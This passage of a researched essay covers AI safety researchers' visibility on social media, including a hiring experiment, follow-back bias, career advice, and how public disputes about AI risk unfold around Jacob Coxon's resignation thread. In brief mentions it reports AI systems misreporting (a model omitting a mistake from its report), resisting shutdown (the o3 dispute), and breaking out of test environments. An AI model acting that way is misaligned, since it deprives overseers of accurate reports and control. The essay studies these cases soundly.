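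The researchers grouped similar candidates before choosing at random who would get a quote-post. They divided candidates by whether they belonged to an underrepresented group and whether they came from a top-30 institution. Within each division, they ranked candidates by their main adviser's citation count and split them into sets of three in that order. Two of every three candidates from underrepresented groups got a quote-post, compared with one of every three other candidates. The analysis adjusts for these different odds.

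| Outcome | Average without a quote-post | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 899 | 3,970 | 2,940 to 5,000 |
| Interviews | 16.6 | 1.2 | −1.0 to 3.5 |
| Campus visits | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Job offers | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.05 to 0.9 |

Views rose by 441%, but campus visits rose by only about a fifth. That is still a useful gain, similar to the advantage of having a paper published or under revision at a journal. Interviews may have increased less because many employers had already sent invitations when the quote-posts appeared.

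The evidence for the extra visit is fairly weak. The confidence interval only just excludes zero, and a fifth of the candidates never reported their results. When Qiu and colleagues allowed for the quote-posts possibly affecting who replied, the range of plausible effects on campus visits included zero. They also found no clear effect on salaries or job satisfaction, and in both groups 92% had found a job by the final survey. The quote-posts may mainly have given candidates more choice.

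Women gained the most. Those who were quote-posted received 0.9 more job offers than other women, who averaged three. In *Can a tweet become a job offer?* (Hindi, 2026), Yan Chen, one of the researchers, says that women are generally less likely to say "I have this great paper", so promotion by someone else may help them more. Rousseau (2026) suggests in *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)* that departments trying to hire more women may have noticed candidates they would otherwise have missed.

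Both explanations are plausible, but the result needs to be replicated. Underrepresented candidates did not benefit detectably more than others, even though 71% of the underrepresented candidates were women. The effect on candidates who were not women was too small to detect, but this does not show that it was smaller than the effect on women.

### The sharer's reputation

The experiment tested endorsement by an established economist, not the candidate's own following. Candidates with a Twitter account got 2.9 more interviews than those without one, after adjusting for institution, publications and number of applications, but they had no clear advantage in campus visits or offers. The accounts were not randomly assigned, and people who are good at making contacts may be more likely both to join Twitter and to get interviews.

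A sharer's large following did not seem to help either. Candidates matched with economists who had fewer followers than the median got 3.6 more interviews than those matched with economists who had more. Candidates matched with highly cited economists, by contrast, got 2.1 more campus visits. The wording of the quote-posts made little difference, and most were fairly neutral.

These comparisons are less reliable than the main result because the researchers matched candidates with economists by topic, and some topics may have had both more famous economists and more jobs. Still, a junior safety researcher would probably gain more from a post by a respected specialist with 5,000 followers than from one by a general AI account with 100,000.

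### Objections to the experiment

When the researchers released a working paper in May 2024, many economists on Twitter objected to the study itself. The candidates had agreed to take part in research and to have their papers promoted, but they did not know that only some of them would get a quote-post.

In *Was This Job Market Study Ethical?*, a Hastings Center essay, research ethicists Douglas MacKay and Katherine Saylor argue that one candidate's gain in this market is another's loss. The experiment may therefore have deprived some candidates of a campus visit or an offer, including some who had never joined it. MacKay and Saylor add that hiring committees may have believed a prominent economist had picked out a paper, when in fact a researcher had asked for the post.

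Qiu and colleagues replied in their working paper, *Social Media and Job Market Success* (2024), that the quote-posts were unlikely to have displaced anyone, since equal shares of both groups found jobs. But a candidate could still have been harmed by ending up in a worse job. They later argued, more convincingly, that economics departments often fail to fill positions because they interview the wrong people, so better information about candidates can lead to more hires overall.

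The objection also affects how to read the result. If a department invited a promoted candidate instead of someone in the control group, the comparison counts that visit twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. If every candidate got a quote-post, such gains would disappear.

Rousseau, an economist at Vanderbilt University, thinks promotion could help even more in the natural sciences, where employers often rely on letters from mentors and invite very few people. AI safety is harder to compare because employers hire throughout the year and many want engineers as much as researchers. The experiment also took place within weeks of Musk's purchase of Twitter, before many academics had left. I expect a respected researcher's endorsement to help in AI safety too, but the figure of one extra visit in five can't be applied there.

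### Who gets followed back

Building a following is easier for some people than for others, even when they post the same things. In *Discrimination in the Formation of Academic Networks*, Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna (2023) created Twitter accounts for fictional economics PhD students. The accounts differed only in gender, race and university, shown through names, photos and profiles. Each account followed randomly chosen economists, and the researchers counted how many followed back.

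According to *Bias in academic networking* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, 80 accounts followed 6,920 people in total. Economists followed back White women from top universities most often (23.9%) and Black men from lower-ranked universities least often (14.4%).

Economists were 12% more likely to follow back White students than Black students, and 21% more likely to follow back students from top universities than those from lower-ranked ones. They followed back Black men from top universities about as often as White men from lower-ranked ones (16.7% and 16.4%). The roughly 15% of economists who followed an organisation concerned with diversity in the profession did not, on average, favour White students, but they favoured students from top universities more than other economists did.

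Women got 25% more follow-backs than men, which is surprising given the evidence of discrimination against women elsewhere in economics. The gap was larger among male users. Ajzenman and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted to support women in the profession, while others may have been looking for social contact. Followers looking for social contact are unlikely to help a woman's career and may make the platform less pleasant for her.

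Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with AI safety researchers. If they behave similarly, an unknown student would find it harder to build a following than an equally good student with a famous university or AI company in their profile. An employer who treats followers as a sign of quality would then partly be counting that prestige twice. Twitter may still be more open than seminars or email, since the experiment did not measure whom economists invite or reply to.

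### What people in AI safety report

Competition for places in the field is intense. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, received roughly 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, and its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS Research concluded that organisations are extremely selective because they lack senior people to supervise newcomers. A following can't increase the number of supervisors, so at best it helps one applicant get a place over another.

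The most detailed advice from someone who hires is in Neel Nanda's 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says AI companies mainly look for research ability and engineering skill. He calls a paper "kind of a portable credential", because good work counts wherever the person did it. He does not list a following among the things employers want, but he recommends making sure people at the company know about the work, for example by writing to them or meeting them at conferences.

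Posting is another way to do this, and Nanda puts a lot of effort into his own threads. He admits that hype can be useful, but warns that experienced researchers can usually tell when a hyped paper has little substance, and think less of its authors. Those researchers may later decide whom to hire. Rousseau says that recruiters in economics also sometimes hold heavy self-promotion against a candidate.

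Public writing helped Nanda. He once challenged himself to publish a blog post every day for a month, and credits this with starting much of the public work that helped build his field. An unedited three-hour video of him reading through a paper got about 30,000 views. But he attributes most of his success to luck, including joining a tiny field just before it grew. His experience may also not be typical, because people who wrote every day for a month and got nothing from it are much less likely to be interviewed about their careers.

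Other accounts are thinner:

- One person posted a plea on LinkedIn in May 2026 to people who had lost their jobs. According to *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post*, it brought 27 calls in 24 hours and a small grant from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. BlueDot counted five course applications that mentioned the post. The author had worked at Google, which probably made readers take the post more seriously.
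- BlueDot hired another person who had taught its course at their university. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* presents this as a way of proving commitment. The teaching was visible to the employer, but it didn't require a following.
- *How to do a PhD in AI safety* tells students that spreading their research is "vitally important". This is advice from experience, with no comparison between students who followed it and students who didn't.

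All of this testimony establishes that posts sometimes lead to calls, grants and useful contacts, but not how often, or whether the same people would have done just as well without posting. Larger surveys have a related problem. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses replies from 123 former participants, but warns that successful people were more likely to reply and that respondents' views about what helped them are subjective.

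Career moves can also bring followers. AI researcher Jason Wei reports in *Some observations from tracking Twitter* that his following grew from 378 in February 2022 to 23,600 in May 2023. His most successful post, which announced that he was joining OpenAI, brought 3,500 new followers within a day, about 15% of all those he gained in the period. His second most successful post was about becoming a research scientist at Google. In cases like these, the job brought the followers, so researchers at OpenAI who have many followers did not necessarily get their jobs because of them.

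Being noticed is most useful at the start of a hiring process. By the final stages, an employer has interviews and work samples, which are much better evidence than an applicant's posts. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* is by someone who reached the final stages at several organisations in 2022 without getting an offer, and who later ran hiring for Apollo Research. The author thinks each organisation chose the right person.

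### The costs of being public

The most predictable downside is lost time. Half an hour on X every working day comes to about 120 hours in a 48-week year, or three working weeks. A researcher could use that time to run another experiment or write the paper that employers want to see. People who would otherwise have spent the half hour reading the news lose less.

Posting can also take up a researcher's attention while they are doing something else. Wei stopped recording his results after noticing that he spent free moments thinking up jokes and clever posts. The jokes weren't good for gaining followers either. A meme about prompting got about 1,200 likes but only 85 new followers, while his news about OpenAI got 3,300 likes and 3,500 followers. Some people in AI safety avoid X because they think it makes users more reactive and concerned with status. I know of no good test of this, but Wei's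 experience is a reason to take it seriously.

The pressure to write posts that spread usually pushes safety researchers to sound more alarmed, or more dismissive, than the evidence justifies. This can reduce their influence at work. Nanda wants DeepMind's safety team to call out scaremongering, because he thinks decision makers will otherwise stop listening when something really is dangerous. A researcher known on X for often predicting disaster may find it harder to persuade a product team to delay a launch.

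Abuse is harder to predict because it depends on the platform and who is posting. A junior researcher whose paper is likely to cause an argument can ask a colleague to read the replies and pass on only the serious criticism.

Mistakes also last longer in public, as Bowman found with his deleted post about Claude. People can judge an established researcher by years of other work, but a student's one bad thread may be the first thing an employer finds. A small account reduces this risk, since few people will see a mistake unless a larger account shares it.

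Employees of AI companies have less freedom in what they post. They generally can't discuss unreleased models or confidential results, and readers may treat a personal opinion as company policy. Some wait until they leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he criticised Anthropic in his resignation thread. Before accepting a job at one of these companies, researchers should ask whether they may write threads about their own papers, whether those threads need approval, and whether any restrictions continue after they leave.

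Researchers who stay off social media risk having colleagues overlook their work. This probably affects some groups more than others. Qiu and colleagues cite research that found women were 28% less likely than men to share their own papers on Twitter. Employers can reduce the disadvantage by asking every applicant for their best piece of work and ignoring follower counts.

Senior researchers can also help by quote-posting good papers by people they don't already work with. The economics experiment supports this more directly than it supports anything else in this section, and a quote-post takes only a few minutes once they have read the paper. Qiu and colleagues propose that the American Economic Association run an account that matches each job candidate with an established economist. MATS could do the same for its participants and make sure every paper gets a post, without leaving some out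 as a control group.

### How visible to be

| Choice | What it involves | Whom it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account | A web page with papers and an email address; co-authors write the threads | People with secure jobs or well-connected co-authors, people at risk of abuse, and anyone who finds feeds hard to put down | Relies on other people to spread the work |
| A small account | A thread for each paper, and answers to questions for a few days | Most technical researchers, especially those looking for a first job | Few strangers will see the posts |
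| An active account | Several posts a week, including comments on other people's work | People whose work depends on a public audience, such as policy advocates and founders who need to recruit or raise money | Takes the most time and brings the most pressure and abuse |

For most early-career technical researchers, I would choose the small account. It gives employers something to find when they search for the researcher, and senior colleagues a post to share. At three papers a year and a day for each announcement and its replies, the account takes three days a year instead of three weeks.

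Some of the time saved could go into emailing people directly. Nanda recommends writing to the first author of a paper or someone who recently joined a team, since they get less email than the team's leader and are more likely to have time to help. The email should be short, put the most important information first, and ideally ask a question the recipient can answer in a minute. A specific question about extending the recipient's experiment can also be better evidence of ability than a popular post.

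Someone who wants an active account can try it for six months and record what comes of it, such as a collaboration, an interview or a useful correction to a paper. They should also record what they didn't finish because of it. If they gained only followers and likes, they can go back to posting about their own papers.

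## Whether public argument improves disagreement about AI risk

Researchers who post actively get drawn into public arguments about how dangerous AI is. Nobody appears to have measured whether these arguments make anyone's views on AI risk more accurate. The closest evidence comes from experiments on political posts, disputes that outsiders can follow post by post, and an eight-week project in which people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why.

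### What would count as improvement

A polite argument can leave everyone as confused as before, and a rude one sometimes exposes a mistake. Four signs of improvement are easier to check than tone:

- People describe the other side's view in words that the other side accepts.
- They name evidence that would change their minds before anyone has it.
- Somebody runs a new test because of the argument.
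- Somebody changes an estimate or withdraws a claim, and explains why.

Agreement alone doesn't show that public argument has helped, because people can agree for bad reasons, such as being tired of insults. People who still disagree may have learned where they differ, which helps whoever chooses the next experiment.

In the invented office experiment, a model left a mistake out of its report in 12 of 100 runs. A critic replies that the model had lost track of the mistake and was not hiding it. The author and the critic could agree to read the model's written reasoning in those 12 runs. If the mistake comes up in the reasoning shortly before the report in nine or more runs, the critic will accept that the model had not lost track of it. If that happens in three or fewer, the author will stop using the word "hide". They could agree on these terms in four short posts, and one of them will have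 to change a claim unless the count is from four to eight.

### What public platforms help and hinder

On X, a critic can raise an objection directly with the person who ran the experiment. People no journal editor would have thought to ask can also join in, such as the users who ran Sakana AI's kernels and found a fault within a day. Public posts also record who took a position and when, so others can later compare a prediction with what happened.

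The argument over o3 and shutdown had some of these benefits, since Palisade tried clearer instructions after people objected to its thread. But Palisade and the Google DeepMind researchers set out their evidence in long reports, which had room for it.

A short post barely has room for the author's own caveats, let alone an opponent's. Summarising the other side fairly leaves fewer words for answering it, so people tend to answer the crudest version of a view. The audience makes this worse, because many of a critic's followers already agree and will reward a good insult straight away. Someone who concedes a point may get less applause, and the other side may share a screenshot of the concession.

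Feed ranking could add to the problem, since X's formula favours posts that get replies, however hostile.

### Experiments on ranking and hostility

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two feeds for the same people. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm had chosen and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

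The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the unranked feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Users were less keen to see the political tweets the algorithm selected than those in the unranked feed, so it was not simply matching their preferences.

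Asking people what they want might not help much either. The researchers built a third feed from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the user's opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment that 1,256 US users of X completed in the summer of 2024, using a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified political posts that showed several signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence. For seven days, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

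| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth towards the other party (0 to 100 scale) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 2.48 degrees colder | 0.17 to 4.79 |

These effects are small, though the researchers estimate that each equals about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, but their emotions did not clearly differ in the survey afterwards. They did not use X significantly less, or like or repost significantly fewer posts. This suggests that X could show less hostility without losing much activity.

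In one result, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. This complicates the claim that ranking rewards hostility.

The third experiment tested X's feed as a whole. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them finished. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction but had no detectable effect on how much people disliked the other party. Switching the ranking off did not reverse the change in opinions, perhaps because people kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them.

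These results are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of one kind of post, while Gauthier and colleagues switched between two complete feeds that both contained some hostility. Together, the three studies are fairly good evidence that ranking can select angry posts, and weaker evidence that it makes people angrier for a long time.

All three studies are mainly about US politics, and X has since changed how it ranks posts. None of them tested whether readers could explain an opposing argument or understood the evidence better. Their findings probably apply more to arguments about whether governments should stop AI companies than to arguments about whether a forecasting bot had seen the answers, which someone can settle by running the code.

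### How quickly people move on

*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, September 2026) tracked posts about AI by 17 communities from January 2025 to August 2026. These included AI researchers, activists for and against AI, and 11 academic disciplines. Mentions of most AI models rose sharply after a release or scandal and soon fell again, but mentions of Claude stayed high from early 2026.

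The researchers examined one burst closely, the reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. They wanted to separate people who responded to the news from people who joined in because accounts they followed were talking about it. For this they adapted a model of how diseases spread:

R₀ = (β/γ) × λ

- **β** is the rate at which discussion passes from one account to a follower.
- **γ** is the rate at which people stop posting about the subject.
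- **λ** measures how strongly the group's network of followers can amplify a discussion.

When R₀ is above 1, a discussion can grow through the network without further news. At the peak, R₀ was 1.81 for activists in favour of AI and 1.08 for those against. The news prompted both groups almost equally, but discussion among those in favour peaked later and took longer to fade. In most groups with enough data, activity peaked about a day and a half after the start of the day when mainstream attention was greatest.

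The study gives no margins of error for R₀ and covers mostly well-known accounts. It counts every post containing "deepseek" equally, whether an insult or a careful correction, so it can't show whether anyone argued well. But if arguments about safety findings fade as quickly as the DeepSeek discussion did, the results of a new experiment that takes three weeks will come out after most of the participants have left.

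### The Coxon thread

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 started the largest public argument about AI risk so far. He had trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. In seven linked posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and if it were self-improving, it would help build its own successors.

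*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were continuing because they expected competitors to be less responsible. He also wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives express more fear in private than in the press.

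He reported no new experiment and released no internal documents. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried that pressure to race would make it do so later (Axios' *Scoop*). He had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes a financial motive less likely, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

The first post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios. It had more than 150 million on 10 September (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*), 169 million by 13 September (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*) and 173 million by 25 September (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). So about two-thirds of the views in the first 17 days came within roughly a day.

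Later posts in the thread got far fewer views. The post with the "end of the decade" warning had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September, about a sixth of the first post's total that day.

### What his colleagues added

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes him as writing that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

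Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote a longer reply in a personal capacity. He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He explained that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them. The plan, as far as there is one, he wrote, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. He also cited recent cases, which others could check, of models breaking out of test environments and into real companies.

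These replies gave the public useful information about what some senior staff believe. They are much weaker evidence of what staff believe overall, because people who disagreed had little reason to contradict a departing colleague in front of millions. Marks's statement that concern rises with seniority is his impression, and he cited no survey to support it.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he did not show how he reached it. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified losing control of AI. But the survey set no deadline, and a 10% chance at any time in the future is much less alarming than a 10% chance within ten years.

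News stories soon mixed up the claims. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon. Hubinger's 10% covered the decade to 2036, and the article correctly named Hubinger as its source. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) objects that people repeated a warning about what "could" happen as if it set a date, and argues that a credible forecast should state which observations would change it. Neither Coxon's thread nor the two replies stated any.

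### Did Coxon propose a remedy?

Forlini complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do, suggested any new law or given examples of negligence. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who pointed out that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

The complaint about evidence is fair. The complaint about remedies is only partly right because, as paddo notes, Coxon suggested in his sixth post that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He did not explain who would impose the ban, which models it would cover or when it would end. People who saw only the opening post would not have known about it. If he had mentioned the ban there, critics could at least have argued about a proposal.

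Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Amodei had just published an essay arguing for a slower pace without halting training. In a blog post that compared the two texts side by side, paddo drew a useful distinction, arguing that the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should control the technology.

### Some better disagreement

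Lambert (2026) gave the most informative technical reply in a newsletter post, *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He defends Coxon's sincerity but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He is more concerned about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks.

Lambert also identifies a step in the argument that he rejects. People who fear self-improving AI expect progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, until nobody can monitor it. Lambert expects what he calls lossy self-improvement, in which AI becomes superhuman in some areas but remains weak in others, and human decisions and the allocation of computing power continue to slow development.

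Researchers could turn this into a prediction with a date. For example, they could choose a measure of AI progress now and predict how much faster it will rise once AI runs most experiments at a particular company. A large acceleration would count against Lambert's view, while steady progress would count against the view he criticises. No reply described here proposed such a test.

Another blogger, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, doubted whether Marks's phrase "similarly bad outcomes" had a definite meaning and suggested breaking risk down into a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. This breakdown wouldn't produce a reliable probability, but it would show whether two people were arguing about the same event.

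### The backlash

Supporters of fast AI development soon attacked Coxon and the groups that shared his concerns. In a study for Model Republic, Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism (a movement that funds much AI safety work) a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR. All nine became much more common just after the resignation.

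Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts connected to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. He named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the advocacy group Leading the Future, among others. Some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were people on the left who saw safety fears as industry hype.

Johnston has a stake in this dispute. He founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (January 2026), he had already alleged a coordinated influencer effort against a bill on chip exports. His stake is a reason to look closely at his method, though not to dismiss his data.

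He searched for posts that made these attacks and looked at who had written them. This can show that connected accounts took part, but not what share of all criticism came from them. The timing is also weak evidence of coordination, because a post with over 100 million views would provoke many critics at once even if they had never spoken to each other. Payments, shared instructions or identical wording would be better evidence.

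Coxon's supporters also did some coordinating. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and three AI policy accounts quote-posted it within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Lambert considers this normal media planning and thinks nobody involved expected the thread to spread so far. The newsletter Obsolete argues that no fake grassroots campaign could produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. That seems right about the total, but a few early reposts by large accounts could still have helped the thread start spreading.

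### Paid campaigns on both sides

WIRED (2026) found stronger evidence of an organised campaign in May. A group called Build American AI gave content creators sample messages, including one in which the speaker has just learned that "China is trying really hard to beat the US in AI". A follower who saw several creators say this could easily have thought each was giving their own opinion.

Taylor Lorenz, who wrote the WIRED story after the campaign offered her money, was also one of Coxon's sharpest critics, so it would have been wrong to assume that everyone attacking the thread was working for the industry.

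Safety groups have also been accused of buying attention. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused the grant-maker Open Philanthropy of paying for a global publicity campaign about the dangers of AI. He cited as evidence a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the US thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The comparison doesn't support his explanation, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

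Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and sends money to three political action committees. Anthropic had given it $20 million and was its only publicly disclosed donor.

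When people are paid to repeat a claim, the number repeating it is a poor guide to how many believe it, though the claim may still be true. Researchers who accept money to post, or whose employer has an interest in the outcome, should disclose this in the post itself so that readers can judge the argument without guessing at the motive.

### Attention and understanding

The thread increased public attention. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the previous year. US senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders continued work on a bill to pause AI development. This attention matters to researchers who think governments have been too slow.

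The size of the audience is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views. Coxon's post eventually got about 28 times as many, though his argument was not that much better. Lichtenberg suggests that growing opposition to data centres had prepared the audience. Availability cascades, which he also describes, can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, because a claim seems more plausible when people keep hearing it.

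The argument after the thread did poorly on the four signs. Lambert and paddo described opposing views with some care, but apparently nobody proposed a new test, and none of the main participants said they had changed their estimates. People learned more about what some AI researchers believe than about whether those beliefs are correct.

### Slower ways to disagree

Forum posts have room for data, code and long objections. On LessWrong, a dispute can continue for months under one post, and newcomers can read it in order. But many readers there already take extinction risk seriously, so some assumptions may go unchallenged. Authors may also keep a claim after a good discussion, as the Center for AI Safety did when it continued to call its forecasting bot superhuman.

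In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a study and agree in advance what would count as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. For eight weeks the two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for questions that might settle the matter.

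| Group | Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. Each group had only 11 people, so a couple of participants could account for the change, and the institute concluded that neither group had moved substantially.

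The participants did better at naming evidence. One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the remaining gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

The sceptics and the worried group also gave unexpectedly similar long-term forecasts. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such harm might come, which an onlooker would struggle to learn from people trading insults about "doomers".

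The project took place in 2023, and people who volunteer for eight weeks of discussion are probably more patient than most. Still, the participants had plenty of time and good reason to listen, and they kept most of their original views, which suggests that hostility and short posts are not the only obstacles to agreement.

Joint papers suit narrower claims. Opponents agree on the method and wording, and each signs the result. The closest example here is the paper in which Thomas Bloom and other mathematicians verified an OpenAI model's result. Bloom's signature was more convincing because he had objected to the company's earlier claim about the Erdős problems. But opponents may take a long time to agree on a draft.

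### Which format suits which dispute

| Dispute | Example | Where to have it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that anyone can look up | Whether somebody had already solved a maths problem | A reply or quote-post |
| A fault in a test | Whether a forecasting bot could find the answers | A short post to raise the alarm, then a forum post with code |
| What a result means | Whether o3 resisted shutdown or misunderstood its instructions | Forum posts and new experiments, followed by a joint paper if the dispute continues |
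| How likely a catastrophe is | Whether self-improving AI would escape human control | An adversarial collaboration with dated questions |
| What society should do | Whether to ban improvements in AI for a time | Public debate, including social media |

The last kind of dispute belongs partly on social media because it involves values as well as evidence. AI experts can estimate the risks of continuing, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept. Coxon's thread was better suited to starting that debate than to settling how large the risk is.

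A researcher in a heated technical exchange can move it to a better format by asking the critic what result would change their mind. If the critic gives a usable answer, the two can write a test in a shared document and post the link where the argument began. If the critic only repeats the accusation, the researcher can end the exchange.

Whoever runs the test should post the result in the original discussion, even if it is dull, and tag the people who argued there.
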